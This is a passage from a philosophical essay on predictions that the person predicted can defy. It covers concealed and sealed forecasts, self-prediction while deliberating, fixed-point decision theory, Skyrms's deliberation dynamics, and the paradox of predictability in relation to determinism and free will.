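A published fingerprint is also a message that the walker can see but can't read, like the circle and the triangle. She might try to make herself unpredictable by going left if the fingerprint's last binary digit is 0 and right if it is 1. If the man knows her plan, he can keep changing the random text until the fingerprint ends in the digit that makes his prediction come true, which takes two tries on average. He can do this for either answer, so her plan lets him choose which way she goes.

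### What silence and conduct give away

A predictor can reveal his prediction without stating it, as Scriven's insurer does when he refuses to cover the driver with the terrible record. Anyone who sees what the insurer does and knows how it depends on his prediction can work out the prediction. To hide it completely, the insurer would have to offer bad drivers the same terms as good ones, which would make the prediction useless to him. He could hide it partly by sometimes refusing people for other reasons, such as having too many customers in one town, because the driver then couldn't be sure why he was refused.

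Scriven's man with the knowing smirk reveals only that he has made a prediction about the marriage, not what it is. This can be enough to spoil the prediction. If he would have been right nine times in ten about an unsuspecting friend, he will be right only half the time once the friend decides by tossing a coin. A predictor who wants to be right should therefore also hide the fact that he has made a prediction. Even this may fail, since Scriven allows that a contrary person may suspect a prediction without any sign of one. The dictator game run by Gorny and colleagues suggests that ordinary people react to secrecy too.

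Silence is also informative if the walker knows when the predictor would speak. Suppose he announces a prediction whenever one would come true if announced, and otherwise says nothing. With two paths, only a walker who does the opposite of what she hears has no fixed point, so she can conclude from his silence that he thinks she is contrary. With three paths, 8 of the 27 possible reaction functions have no fixed point, so she can conclude only that he thinks hers is one of those eight.

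He can blur this by sometimes keeping quiet with other people too. Suppose a quarter of all walkers are contrary, and he is silent with all of them and with a share s of the rest. The probability that a walker is contrary, given that he says nothing to her, is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75s).

If s is 0, the chance that she is contrary, given his silence, is 100%. If he is silent with a third of the others, it falls to 50%. It falls to 25%, where nobody can learn anything about her from his silence, only if he never announces a prediction to anyone. Hiding who is contrary therefore leaves many people without a true prediction they could have had.

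The walker can learn that she is contrary without learning which way the man expects her to turn, so his private prediction may still come true. Other policies can reveal the prediction. Suppose the left-hand path is flooded, and the man speaks only when he expects someone to take it. A walker who knows this and hears nothing can infer that he expects her to go right. If she is determined to prove him wrong, she goes left into the water. His silence revealed his prediction as an announcement would have, so he should have included it in his model along with the things he might say.

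### Comparing the options

The table assumes that the agent is contrary and that the predictor has a good model of her.

| | Is what she sees or hears true? | Is his private prediction correct? | Is it useful to her before she acts? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer in a code** | yes, if he finds a symbol that passes his test | yes, until she learns the code | no | yes, if he fixed the code beforehand and doesn't pretend she can read it |
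| **Lie** | no | yes, until she sees through it | no, and it misleads her about what he expects | no |
| **Sealed prediction** | yes, but she can't read it yet | yes, unless she works it out | no | yes |
| **Silence with no record** | he states nothing | perhaps, but nobody can check | only if she can infer something from it | usually, unless he has promised to tell her |

A sealed prediction is the best way to test whether someone can predict a contrary agent. A coded answer has few advantages over a sealed one, and the agent may react to the symbols or learn to read them. A predictor who lies to the agent can make an equally accurate private prediction, but he needs a sealed record to prove it, and with that record he doesn't need the lie.

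None of these options helps someone who wants to know what she herself will do. Scriven similarly concludes that God could know what a contrary person will do only by keeping that knowledge from her or by taking away her ability to be contrary.

The predictor may still be able to tell the contrary walker something true and useful about how she reacts, such as "Whichever way I say you'll turn, you'll go the other way." She might want to prove that wrong too, but she could do so only by taking a path he had named, and he can decline to name one. The insurer can do even better with a conditional warning. "You will have another serious accident if you go on driving like this" is honest, and remains true if the driver slows down. Without the condition, the warning may be false if the driver listens, and it is also a lie if the insurer expects him to listen.

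## Predicting your own decision while you are making it

A person who predicts her own choice knows the prediction as soon as she makes it. She therefore can't hide it from herself until she has chosen, or privately predict one thing while telling herself another. She may also be unable to work out what she will do without making up her mind, in which case she makes the prediction and the decision together.

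Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, gives the example of Jones, who predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as usual, and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better. Oldenquist also sets out an argument that Jones could never be sure of such a prediction, even if he knew every past event and every law of nature:

1. Jones infers that the causes at work are enough to make him decide on the easy way out.
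2. His inference is a new event, and it might change his mind. He has to check that the causes and the inference together don't lead to a different decision.
3. If he finds that they don't, this finding is another new event, which he also has to check, and so on without end.

The host with the guest avoided a similar regress by testing cards on a model that didn't include himself. Jones can't do this, because an accurate model of Jones has to include him testing the cards and learning the results.

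But the argument rules out only a complete check. A woman who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years, often while thinking "I'm about to order coffee", has excellent evidence that the thought doesn't stop her. She doesn't need to examine every cause if further thoughts about the forecast make less and less difference to her decision.

### MacKay's argument about your brain

The physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay based an account of free choice on this problem. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines a man choosing between porridge and prunes. An observer who knows the state of the man's brain and keeps quiet might be able to predict his choice. If the observer shows him the prediction, reading it changes the brain state it was based on, and the man can treat the prediction as an invitation to choose. MacKay thought any attempt to allow for this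 change would go on forever.

In a later lecture, *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) accepted that some predictions can allow for their own effect. If a scientist describes how fast you are breathing, reading the description may excite you and change your breathing. The scientist can calculate this effect beforehand and give you a description that will be correct once you have read it (a fixed point). MacKay denied that the scientist could do the same for the part of your brain that stores your beliefs, because that part would already have to be in the state that believing the description would produce.

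That seems too strong, because the scientist can describe the state your brain will be in after you have read and believed the description. MacKay's 1982 book *Science and the Quest for Meaning* allows for this, in a passage that Dubuc (1985) quotes in an online discussion. The argument there has four steps:

1. Every change in what you believe involves a change in your brain.
2. A complete description of your brain in the near future therefore can't be equally correct whether or not you believe it.
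3. If the description leaves out the effect of your believing it, then believing it makes it incorrect.
4. If the scientist adjusts it so that you would be correct to believe it, it is correct only if you do believe it, "so you would not be mistaken to disbelieve it!"

We can compare these descriptions with a forecast of an eclipse.

| | You never see it | You read and believe it | You read and reject it |
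|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of an eclipse** | true | true | true |
| **Your brain as it would be if you saw nothing** | true | false | false |
| **Your brain as it would be if you believed the description** | false | true | false |

MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, says that the predicted date of an eclipse can require your "unconditional assent". If you accept the theory and the data, you are logically committed to the date, whether you like it or not. You are not committed in this way to any complete description of your brain in the near future. MacKay concludes that your brain's near future is open and undetermined for you, even if your brain works like a clock.

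The argument is sound for complete descriptions of a brain, but a prediction of an act contains almost none of that detail. Suppose the man at breakfast always has porridge, and would have it today whether he believed the prediction "You'll have porridge", rejected it or never heard it. The prediction is true in all three cases, so he would be mistaken to reject it. His reaction function determines whether the truth of a forecast about his breakfast depends on his believing it, and this may differ from one breakfast to another.

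Even when a forecast depends on assent, the outcome may already be fixed. Suppose a machine accepts any card with a hole in one corner and rejects all others, showing a green light when it accepts a card and a red light when it rejects one. A card with a hole reads "The light will be green". This would be true if the machine accepted the card and false if it rejected it, but the machine can only accept it because the card has a hole.

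In the discussion after the 1960 lecture, Major Hume asked whether a computer program could be in the same situation as the man. MacKay agreed that the same logic could apply to a program, but replied that computers handle only symbols of beliefs, so the question of what is true *for* the computer doesn't arise. His reply makes the argument depend on what a person is. If the same logic applies to a program that nobody regards as free, it can't by itself show that a person's choice is open.

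Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, objects that MacKay assumes the agent is free to believe the prediction or not. If everything about the agent is determined, a complete prediction will also cover his response to it. A scientist can correctly tell someone "You will believe this" if that person is certain to believe it. Feucht thinks that "You will not believe this" has no settled truth value, but it is true if the person doesn't believe it.

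MacKay's argument establishes a difference between forecasts of your own beliefs and forecasts of eclipses. You can look up the date of an eclipse and accept it, but you can't find out what you are about to believe in the same way if the answer depends on whether you accept it. You still have to decide whether to accept the forecast, although an onlooker may already know what you will decide.

### Can a deliberating person put odds on her own options?

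Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deciding can assign any probability to what she will do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that she can't, a thesis known as *deliberation crowds out prediction*. James Joyce and Alan Hájek argue that she can.

One argument for the thesis uses bets. Philosophers often measure how strongly someone believes something by the most she would pay for a ticket that pays out if it is true. Suppose going left is worth £5 to the walker and going right is worth £4. She would pay up to £9 for a ticket that pays £10 if she goes right, because she could buy it, go right and gain 4 + 10 − 9 = £5, the same as going left without it. She would pay up to £10 for a ticket that pays £10 if she goes left. Read as probabilities, these prices are 90% for right and 100% for left, which add up to 190%. The prices reflect what she can earn by choosing and don't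 measure which way she expected to go.

This shows that betting is a bad way to measure such beliefs, but she may still have them. A boxer who can lose on purpose has the same effect on bets about his own match, yet he can think he will probably win.

Levi worries that assigning probabilities to your own acts would make the theory of rational choice useless as a guide to choosing. Suppose the walker is sure that she will choose the better path. Once she works out that left is better, she gives right a probability of zero. If that means right is no longer an option, then "choose the best of your options" doesn't help her, because she has only one. The argument depends on the assumption that she can't take a path she is certain she won't take.

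Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) replies to these and other arguments for the thesis. Hájek also points out what the thesis would cost. The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(S given A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

If the walker has no probability for going left, she can't use this formula to work out how likely a flood is given that she goes left. Gaps of this kind would appear every time anyone deliberated rationally.

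In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and a real puzzle behind it. Vavova describes the thesis as a claim about evidence: while you are deciding what to do, it isn't rational to take into account predictions of what you are likely to do. On this reading, you could assign a probability to your own act and still be wrong to use it in deciding.

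Some of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the thesis holds if we define degrees of belief by betting behaviour, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, and fails if we extend the definition slightly. On this account, Joyce rejects the thesis because of how he uses words such as "belief", "intention" and "prediction", but agrees with its defenders on the substance. If a woman who is still deciding is "70% inclined to go left", one side can call this a belief and the other an unfinished intention.

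### When the odds matter to the choice

Joyce thinks that probabilities for acts are harmless because they drop out of the calculation of what to do. Askell quotes the argument in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*. The expected value of an act A is

Exp(A) = Σ P(S‖A) × u(A, S),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, P(S‖A) is the probability of S if she does A, and u(A, S) is the value of doing A in that state. The probability of A itself doesn't appear.

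Suppose a dry left-hand path is worth 10 to the walker, a flooded one is worth 0, and the chance of a flood is 20%. Going left is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, whether she thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to go that way. The conditional-probability formula gives the same result: if her probability of going left rises from 0.1 to 0.9, her probability of "flood and left" rises from 0.02 to 0.18, so the probability of a flood given that she goes left stays at 0.2. Joyce concludes that the theory never permits the reasoning "I'm likely to do it, so I should", which he considers always fallacious.

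Askell replies that someone may enjoy defying predictions of what he will do, including his own. His expectation is then a good reason for acting. Suppose the walker values going left at 5, going right at 4 and surprising herself at an extra 2. These are the same numbers as the guest's in matching pennies, but the guest wanted to surprise her host. If the walker is sure she will go left, right is better (6 against 5). If she is sure she will go right, left is better (7 against 4). She is indifferent only if she gives herself a 75% chance of going left, just as the guest was indifferent when her host guessed "tea" three quarters of the time. Joyce's equation still applies, because we can count what she expected as part of the outcome, but her probability for the act no longer drops out.

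A person's expectation about whether she will act can also affect how well the act turns out. A diver who doubts that she will go through with a dive may do it badly. In that case P(S‖A), the chance of a clean dive if she dives, depends on how likely she thinks she is to dive. Joyce's argument assumes no such dependence.

### Being certain and still having to decide

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that you can come to expect to lose a match either by predicting it or by deciding it, but that you answer a different question in each case. You predict that you will lose from evidence, such as your opponent's skill, and anyone else could do the same. To decide to lose, you consider the reasons for losing, and nobody else can settle that question for you.

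Even if you are certain what you will do, you still have to decide to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but this belief doesn't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to, and you will decide to because something about walking seems good to you.

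Some philosophers think you can't be certain that you will do something and still be deciding whether to do it. Oldenquist agrees that someone who believes he will do something can't deliberate about whether to do it, even if he believes it is up to him. Hieronymi thinks this confuses what is certain with what your decisions can't affect. If you have a 30% chance of developing an illness and nothing you do will change it, the outcome is uncertain but there is nothing to decide. If you are certain that you will marry your partner, the marriage still depends on your decision, so it would be absurd to just wait for it to happen.

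Hieronymi uses another case to answer the possible objection that you are certain of the marriage only because you have already decided. In this case, your certainty comes from a friend who knows you well and is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgement and agree that you will. But you don't yet see the reasons for adopting as your friend expects you to see them, so you still have to decide. As you come to see them that way, your confidence in the forecast only grows.

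This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that certainty always ends deliberation. It works because your reasons support the act that is forecast. Reasons and forecast conflict in the case of Professor Procrastinate, a well-known character in this literature, who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. He can make his prediction self-defeating by placing a bet that raises the cost of failing. If he can't find any such method, he can decline the invitation.

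A forecast of one's own weakness can also become an excuse. Hieronymi discusses two cases from the philosopher Stephen White about Pierre, who knows a friend's secret and is bad at keeping secrets. In one, Pierre reasons that he will let it out eventually, so he may as well tell it now and impress the popular crowd. In the other, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do more harm. He makes the same forecast in both cases, but he seems irresponsible only in the first. White argues that people shouldn't use their own expected wrongdoing to gain benefits they would otherwise have to give up. Hieronymi gives a slightly different account, in which the reasons behind Pierre's second-best plan should be ones he would still want to act on if he could rely on himself.

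The version of the thesis that Vavova describes therefore seems too strict as a general ban. In the second case, Pierre would do more damage if he ignored the evidence about himself. But that evidence concerns a later choice, which he can plan around much as he would plan around someone else's.

### Expectations that make themselves true

David Velleman's 1989 book *Practical Reflection* ties prediction more closely to decision than Hieronymi does. According to Velleman, people have a strong desire to know what they are doing, and they satisfy it mainly by doing what they expect to do. An intention, in his account, is an expectation that makes itself true in this way. Someone wondering what she will have for lunch can expect salad or soup, and she will be right either way. She has the same reaction function as the walker who does as she is told, except that she tells herself what she will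 do.

Real people's expectations have less power than this, since many who predicted a good deed in the experiments on self-prediction still didn't do it.

A reviewer of the book objects that these expectations can't be knowledge even when they come true, because knowledge should depend on the facts and here the fact depends on the expectation. The diner also forms her expectation of salad without justification, since she has none until she has formed it. According to the reviewer, when she tells a waiter "I'll have the salad", she is both giving an instruction and making a prediction that relies on it. An intention would likewise have to contain a decision, followed by a belief about what she will do.

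The point about justification seems only half right. The diner may know from many earlier lunches that she has whatever she expects to have. So before she forms any expectation today, she has good evidence that she will have salad if she expects salad, and soup if she expects soup. Her evidence would support whichever expectation she forms, but the reviewer is right that it doesn't favour one over the other. She needs some other reason to expect salad, presumably that she wants it.

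### Choosing the best expectation that would be true

*Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, makes this into a general rule. The essay *FixDT* credits the name, and much of the theory, to the researcher Scott Garrabrant. In standard decision theory, an agent starts with a probability for each event. In FixDT she starts with a map b, which takes any probabilities she might settle on and gives the probabilities that the events would then have. It is her own picture of how the world, including herself, reacts to her expectations. She has to satisfy two constraints:

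- **Epistemic:** she must settle on probabilities p with b(p) = p, so that her expectations don't refute themselves.
- **Instrumental:** among all such fixed points, she must choose one with the highest expected value.

If she thinks her expectations affect nothing, b gives the same output for every input. It then has only one fixed point, so she has nothing to choose, as in ordinary forecasting.

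The philosopher William James popularised the example of a climber who can get off a ledge only by jumping over a gap. If she expects to make the jump, she runs at it properly and succeeds, but if she expects to fall short, she hesitates and does. Both expectations are fixed points, and no evidence about her legs or the width of the gap favours one over the other. Under FixDT, she should expect to succeed.

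With probabilities, let p be the chance she gives herself of landing. Suppose her real chance is 10% if p is 0.3 or lower and 90% if p is 0.7 or higher, and rises in a straight line in between:

b(p) = 2p − 0.5.

| Chance she expects | Chance she then has | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | yes |
| 30% | 10% | no |
| 50% | 50% | yes |
| 80% | 90% | no |
| 90% | 90% | yes |
| 100% | 90% | no |

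If landing is worth 10 and falling is worth 0, the three fixed points are worth 1, 5 and 9, so she should settle on 90%. The epistemic constraint keeps this from being wishful thinking. It rules out being certain that she will land, because even if she were certain, her chance would be only 90%.

A jump in b can leave her without a fixed point, just as Bob's threshold rule left the prediction machine without one. The sentence "The probability I give this sentence is below one half" is an example. *FixDT* avoids the problem by requiring b to be continuous, and defends this requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself. An agent with a continuous map always has a fixed point, but its map will be wrong close to the threshold.

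The theory can also treat acts as expectations. An engineer could wire a robot's motor to the robot's own probability that the motor will turn on, so that a high probability starts it and a low one stops it. The robot then picks the best fixed point and the motor follows, with no separate list of actions to choose from. This is close to Velleman's account of lunch, except that a wire, rather than a desire for self-knowledge, connects the expectation to the act.

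### Learning which expectations would come true

The climber needs a correct map to choose well, but *FixDT* casts doubt on whether she could learn one. After each jump she observes only whether she landed, not what would have happened if she had expected something else.

Suppose she gives equal weight to two hypotheses about how her confidence affects her jumps. One is the true map b. The other, h, is gloomier and pulls every expectation halfway towards 10%:

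h(p) = (p + 0.1)/2.

At an expectation of 90%, b gives 90% and h gives 50%, so her combined map gives 70%, and 90% is no longer a fixed point. The only fixed point of the combined map is 10%, so she settles there and lands one jump in ten. At 10% both hypotheses predict exactly this, so no number of failures will count against h, the gloomier one. The false forecast in Hudson's intensive care unit persisted for the same reason, since the hospital never tried the option that would have shown it was false.

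She is more likely to learn fixed points that attract nearby expectations. If she expects 80%, her actual chance is 90%, so her record will tend to correct her upwards. The fixed point at 50% repels, as the one at 60% did in the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run. If she keeps correcting, she ends at 90% from a start of 52%, and at 10% from a start of 48%. *FixDT* suggests that agents might learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones, which is a problem when the best fixed point repels. A commenter on the essay doesn't see why choosing only among the attracting ones would be so bad, and sketches how an agent could learn in this way which of two systems it controls.

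The climber could also try to be deliberately optimistic. The essay imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their figures. The executives tell them to report 10% less than they believe, but viewers can correct for this, and the reported numbers are no longer anyone's real estimates. If the climber adds ten points to her honest estimate, she has the same problem, because she knows how many points she added and can subtract them.

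### Deliberating in small steps

FixDT requires the agent to survey all the fixed points and pick the best. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms describes a less demanding method, in which the agent starts from her present inclinations and adjusts them. Skyrms gives her probabilities for her own acts, although Levi and Spohn say he shouldn't. He uses these probabilities to record how far her deliberation has got. She calculates what each act is worth given her current probabilities, shifts some probability towards the acts that look better than average, and recalculates, because the shift may have changed what the acts are worth. She stops when no further shift looks worthwhile.

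Suppose the climber can now also walk round the gap, which is worth 6. Let x be her probability that she will jump. A half-hearted jump is dangerous, so let her chance of landing also be x, which makes jumping worth 10x. Her present state of mind is worth the average

U = x × 10x + (1 − x) × 6.

Under one of Skyrms's rules, the excess of an act is the amount by which it beats this average, or zero if it doesn't beat it. Her new probability of jumping is

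(x + excess of jumping) / (1 + sum of both excesses).

| Step | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 33% | 77% |
| 2 | 18% | 83% |
| 3 | 10% | 88% |

Jumping and walking round are both worth 6 when the climber is 60% sure she will jump. If she starts out less sure than that, she talks herself into walking round and gets 6. If she starts out more sure, she talks herself into jumping and gets 10. Either way, her final expectation matches what she does. Under FixDT, she should jump in both cases, because being certain that she will jump is the best of the expectations that would be true if she held them.

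Skyrms's method is more realistic about what a person can do in the middle of a decision, because each step uses only her present state of mind. FixDT gives the better result if she can adopt an expectation because having it would benefit her. But someone who has just noticed that she is 50% likely to back out may not be able to become certain of jumping simply by seeing that certainty would help.

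The walker who enjoys surprising herself can also deliberate by adjusting her estimate of the chance that she will go left in small steps. She raises the estimate when it is below 75%, because left then looks better, and lowers it when it is above 75%, because right then looks better. If the steps are small enough, she settles at 75%. That forecast will be accurate if she then leaves the choice to a device that picks left with 75% probability. If she instead decides to go left, she becomes certain that she will, and right looks better again.

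## What a defeated prediction shows about determinism and free will

Someone who defies a prediction may feel she has proved that nothing settled her choice in advance. The economist Caplan turns this feeling into an argument in *A Short Essay on the Freedom of the Will*. Suppose neurophysiologists have an equation that predicts everything you do, accounting for your reaction to the equation, your reaction to knowing this, and so on. The equation predicts that you will now raise your arm. Caplan asks whether you seriously believe you couldn't keep your arm down. If you could, he concludes, your mind must be free.

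Caplan uses "free will" to mean the ability to choose more than one thing while every other causal factor in the universe stays the same. Philosophers call this *libertarian* free will. It is incompatible with *determinism*, the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. Caplan doesn't think chance would give a person free will, because someone whose acts depended on the roll of a die would still be a puppet.

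His argument against determinism has five steps:

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws imply whether you will raise your arm.
2. A predictor who knew the past and the laws, and made no mistakes, could work out which it will be.
3. He could then tell you.
4. Whatever he tells you, you can do the opposite.
5. His prediction would then be false although he had made no mistake, so determinism is false.

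Philosophers call the conflict between a perfect predictor and an agent who defies its predictions the *paradox of predictability*. They often call the predictor Laplace's demon, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future.

Ismael describes a box that shows something is wrong with the argument. It flashes red when it receives "green" and green when it receives "red", and anyone could build it on a tabletop under Newton's laws. Syrakos gives a computer program of a few lines that prompts the user to predict whether it will print "true" or "false", then prints the other. Both defeat every prediction they receive, but both are deterministic and neither has free will.

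If telling you means telling you truthfully, the third step is the faulty one. Suppose you would do the opposite of whatever the demon announces, and the demon's make-up leads it to say "up" in such cases. It says "up", and you keep your arm down. The past and the laws implied both the announcement and your response, and an onlooker who knew enough could have predicted both. The demon can also know that your arm will stay down, but if it had said "down", you would have raised it. Caplan asks why the equations couldn't compensate for your knowledge of the prediction. They can give the correct act for each announcement, but that doesn't make either announcement true when your reaction makes both false.

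### Three assumptions that can't all be true

Amanda Askell's essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, which introduced rebellious Bob, reduces the puzzle to three assumptions:

- **Prediction:** there is a process f that always predicts accurately what any process will do.
- **Rebellion:** there is a process g that, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
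- **Co-implementation:** someone successfully runs g with f's prediction as its input.

If we drop Prediction, we reach Askell's conclusion about Bob, that even full information about a person isn't always enough to predict him. This is a small concession if the predictor can make a second prediction and keep it private, since that one can be right.

Dropping Rebellion is the usual response to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather before his father's conception. Something must stop him, or he wouldn't exist. In the prediction case, dropping Rebellion would mean that Bob, or the box, must break down whenever the prediction comes from a perfect predictor. That is hard to believe, because the same signal enters the box whether a perfect predictor or a child presses the button. Askell finds dropping Rebellion more plausible for self-prediction, since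 Bob may be unable to avoid forecasting his act correctly between deciding and acting.

We could instead drop Co-implementation and say that perfect predictors and rebels both exist but never meet. For example, the machine might print gibberish every time Bob is due to see its answer. Askell replies that we often have no independent reason to believe that predictors and rebels never meet.

The assumption that Bob's behaviour can be predicted is therefore the easiest to give up. We can drop it and still accept determinism, since Bob follows a deterministic rule throughout. But we still need to know what kind of prediction determinism allows.

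### Predictors inside and outside the universe

In 2010 the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguished two kinds of predictor. An *external* predictor is outside the universe, so nothing in the universe can react to its predictions. An *embedded* predictor, such as a person or a computer, is part of the universe, and its predictions are physical events that have effects. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that, on their view, the paradox arises only if the predictor is embedded, the agent learns the prediction, and she acts against it. The predictor then fails even though they allow it unlimited knowledge and computing power.

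The distinction between predictors inside and outside the universe is sound, but a prediction's success depends on whether it reaches the agent, not on where the predictor is. The man at the fork is inside the universe, and his prediction can be correct if it stays sealed. A being outside the universe that told the walker its forecast would fail, as the man does when he reveals his.

Victor Gijsbers, whose reply Takács also describes, objects that even a silent external predictor can fail. The predictor calculates the future from the initial state and the laws. If the agent can make the same calculation, she can do the opposite of the result, and the predictor is wrong too.

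This is true of any calculation that the agent can finish in time. But an external predictor could simulate the whole universe, including the agent, moment by moment. If she tried to run the same simulation, she would have to simulate herself simulating herself, and she would not finish before she had to act. The external predictor's simulation would include her running out of time and what she did next.

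### The halting problem

Gijsbers traces the paradox to a theorem by the mathematician Alan Turing. The *halting problem* is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. We can prove that nobody can write one:

1. Suppose a program H always gives the correct answer.
2. Write a program D that asks H whether D itself will stop.
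3. If H answers "it will stop", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it will run forever", D stops.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

D defeats H in the same way that the box defeats the demon, by doing the opposite of what was predicted. Gijsbers concludes that someone could know deterministic laws perfectly and still be unable to predict everything.

Syrakos thinks comparing the paradox to the halting problem is misleading, because the halting problem is about whether something will *ever* happen, while the paradox is about what happens at a definite time, such as which light comes on at noon. We can find out what state a program will be in after a trillion steps by running it that long. But suppose we use a simulation to find out whether an immortal human machine will ever say "abibliophobia". If the machine hasn't said it after a thousand simulated years, it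 may still say it in year 1,001.

Syrakos seems right about the box. It has two inputs and two outputs, and anyone can write down what it will do in each case, so nothing about it is uncomputable. It shares with Turing's proof the trick of consulting a predictor and reversing the answer. The comparison works better when nobody announces the prediction and the agent has to calculate it herself, as in Scriven's proof.

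The physicist Seth Lloyd has used the halting problem to explain why people *feel* free. In general, Lloyd argues, you can't find out what you will decide without doing something at least as complex as deciding. Ismael replies that a faster method wouldn't change much, because you could treat its result as one more piece of information and decide otherwise.

### Whether anyone could know enough

Ismael's own explanation begins with the point that, to predict what the box will do, the demon would have to know that its list of past events is complete. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, determines what the box will do by itself, because the pull of a body not on the list could change the result. Collecting more items cannot show anyone inside the universe that the list is complete.

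In relativity the obstacle is easier to picture, because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose the demon makes its announcement at noon and the box flashes one second later. A burst of radiation that starts 200,000 km away at noon reaches the box in about two thirds of a second, in time to disrupt it, but no signal from the burst could have reached the demon by noon.

Ismael thinks these limits keep determinism consistent. Without them, someone could give information that fixes the future to a device built to prevent that future. The result would be a contradiction, as with a rocket imagined by the philosopher John Earman. The rocket fires a probe into its own past unless it has already detected the probe's return, so it would fire the probe only if it didn't fire it.

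Dorst objects that the demon doesn't need knowledge, because a correct guess is enough. Suppose it has collected every fact and guesses that its list is complete. The guess may well be right, but the box will still defeat the prediction based on it. Dorst also doubts that every deterministic universe has such limits on knowledge. One could resemble John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that fill and empty according to simple rules about their neighbours. If the grid had marked edges, an inhabitant might visit all of it and learn its complete state.

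A more ordinary case also gives reason to doubt that missing information explains the demon's failure. An engineer with the wiring diagram can say what the box will flash after "red" and after "green", and will almost never be wrong, even if she knows nothing about distant radiation. She fails only when she has to supply the input herself and make it match the output. The second part of Ismael's account is that every route from the data to the flash passes through the prediction, which interferes with the result. That interference seems enough to explain the demon's failure.

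### Laws as a summary of what happens

Dorst prefers an explanation that Ismael gave in the 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* but had abandoned by 2019. The explanation depends on the Humean view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, and so summarise events instead of making them happen.

If the demon is right about the past and calculates correctly, but the box proves its prediction false, then it must have been wrong about the laws. If the laws already exist when the demon guesses them, Dorst finds it mysterious that a box in the future should prevent a correct guess. On the Humean view, the laws summarise events that include the demon's prediction and the box's flash, so the guess helps to make itself wrong. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody someone is playing on a piano by striking a note on the same piano.

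Dorst illustrates the mystery with two academics. Avi has made an educated guess about the past state of the universe and its laws. Her envious colleague Trey plans to build a box, calculate what her guess implies about the box, and feed the result into it. If he calculates correctly, her guess must be wrong, however she revises it, so she has a reason to bake him cookies.

Dorst admits that the Humean explanation has a drawback. It works only if future events don't exist yet, because otherwise there is already a fact about what the complete summary contains, and Avi could guess it. But the theory that only the present exists seems to conflict with some of our best physics.

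There is a cheaper explanation of Avi's trouble, which is that Trey can't calculate correctly. Suppose her guess is right in every detail. It then implies that the box will flash the opposite of whatever answer Trey feeds in. No calculation of his can end in the right answer, so he will make a mistake or fail to finish in time. Syrakos has an example from arithmetic. Let x be a quantity that you have to predict, and let your prediction p affect it, so that

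x = 1 + p.

You can't make p equal to x, and nobody needs a new theory of addition to explain why.

The Humean view may still matter for free will. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws and the remote past, and since neither is up to us, our acts aren't up to us either. Helen Beebee and Alfred Mele replied in 2002 that a Humean can question whether the laws are beyond our influence, because our acts are among the events the laws summarise. Their reply doesn't depend on the paradox, so a simpler explanation of Trey's failure wouldn't undermine it.

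### An instruction that nobody can follow

Syrakos shows where a calculation like Trey's would break down. A sealed room contains the row of dominoes and a computer that announces its prediction by moving the block with a mechanical arm. The computer simulates the whole room, including itself, one moment at a time. When the simulation reaches the moment the arm moves, it can't continue without the block's new position. That position depends on what the computer predicts about the last domino at a later moment, which the simulation hasn't reached.

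According to Syrakos, the paradox shows nothing about determinism. The demon must bring about one of two situations: either the last domino falls with the block right behind it, or it stays up with the block further away. The demon fails because the laws governing the dominoes reliably rule out both. If those laws were less strict, and dominoes sometimes fell through blocks, it might succeed.

This seems the best diagnosis, because it explains the box, the dominoes and the raised arm without new claims about knowledge, time or laws. The paradox still shows that a good enough predictor could not always *tell* us what we will do, although people often take determinism to mean that it could.

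Syrakos also argues that a computer can't fully simulate its own future even if nobody asks it to announce anything. Suppose it runs at twice the speed of real time. After 5 seconds it has worked out its complete state at 10 seconds. But at 10 seconds its memory will hold its state at 20 seconds, which contains its state at 40, and so on. A finite memory would have to hold an infinite future, which is possible only if the computer is idle and its state never changes. The argument covers only complete simulations, so it doesn't rule out a person correctly predicting what she will have for lunch.

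Takács uses self-prediction to reach a much stronger conclusion, that the paradox refutes *scientific determinism*. This doctrine, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that scientific methods could in principle calculate every event in advance. In Takács's example, which adapts MacKay's argument, Peter's brain works like a computer and calculates his future decision, which he then reads from a monitor. Like MacKay's argument, the example shows only that the prediction *may* fail once Peter has read it, since he might still decide as predicted.

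Peter does have a problem if he is set on defying any prediction he reads. One such case is enough to refute a doctrine that every event can be predicted, if the doctrine requires a predictor inside the universe who can't avoid learning his own prediction. But it doesn't refute determinism as defined earlier, because the past and the laws of nature may still fix what Peter reads and what he does next.

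### What defiance shows about freedom

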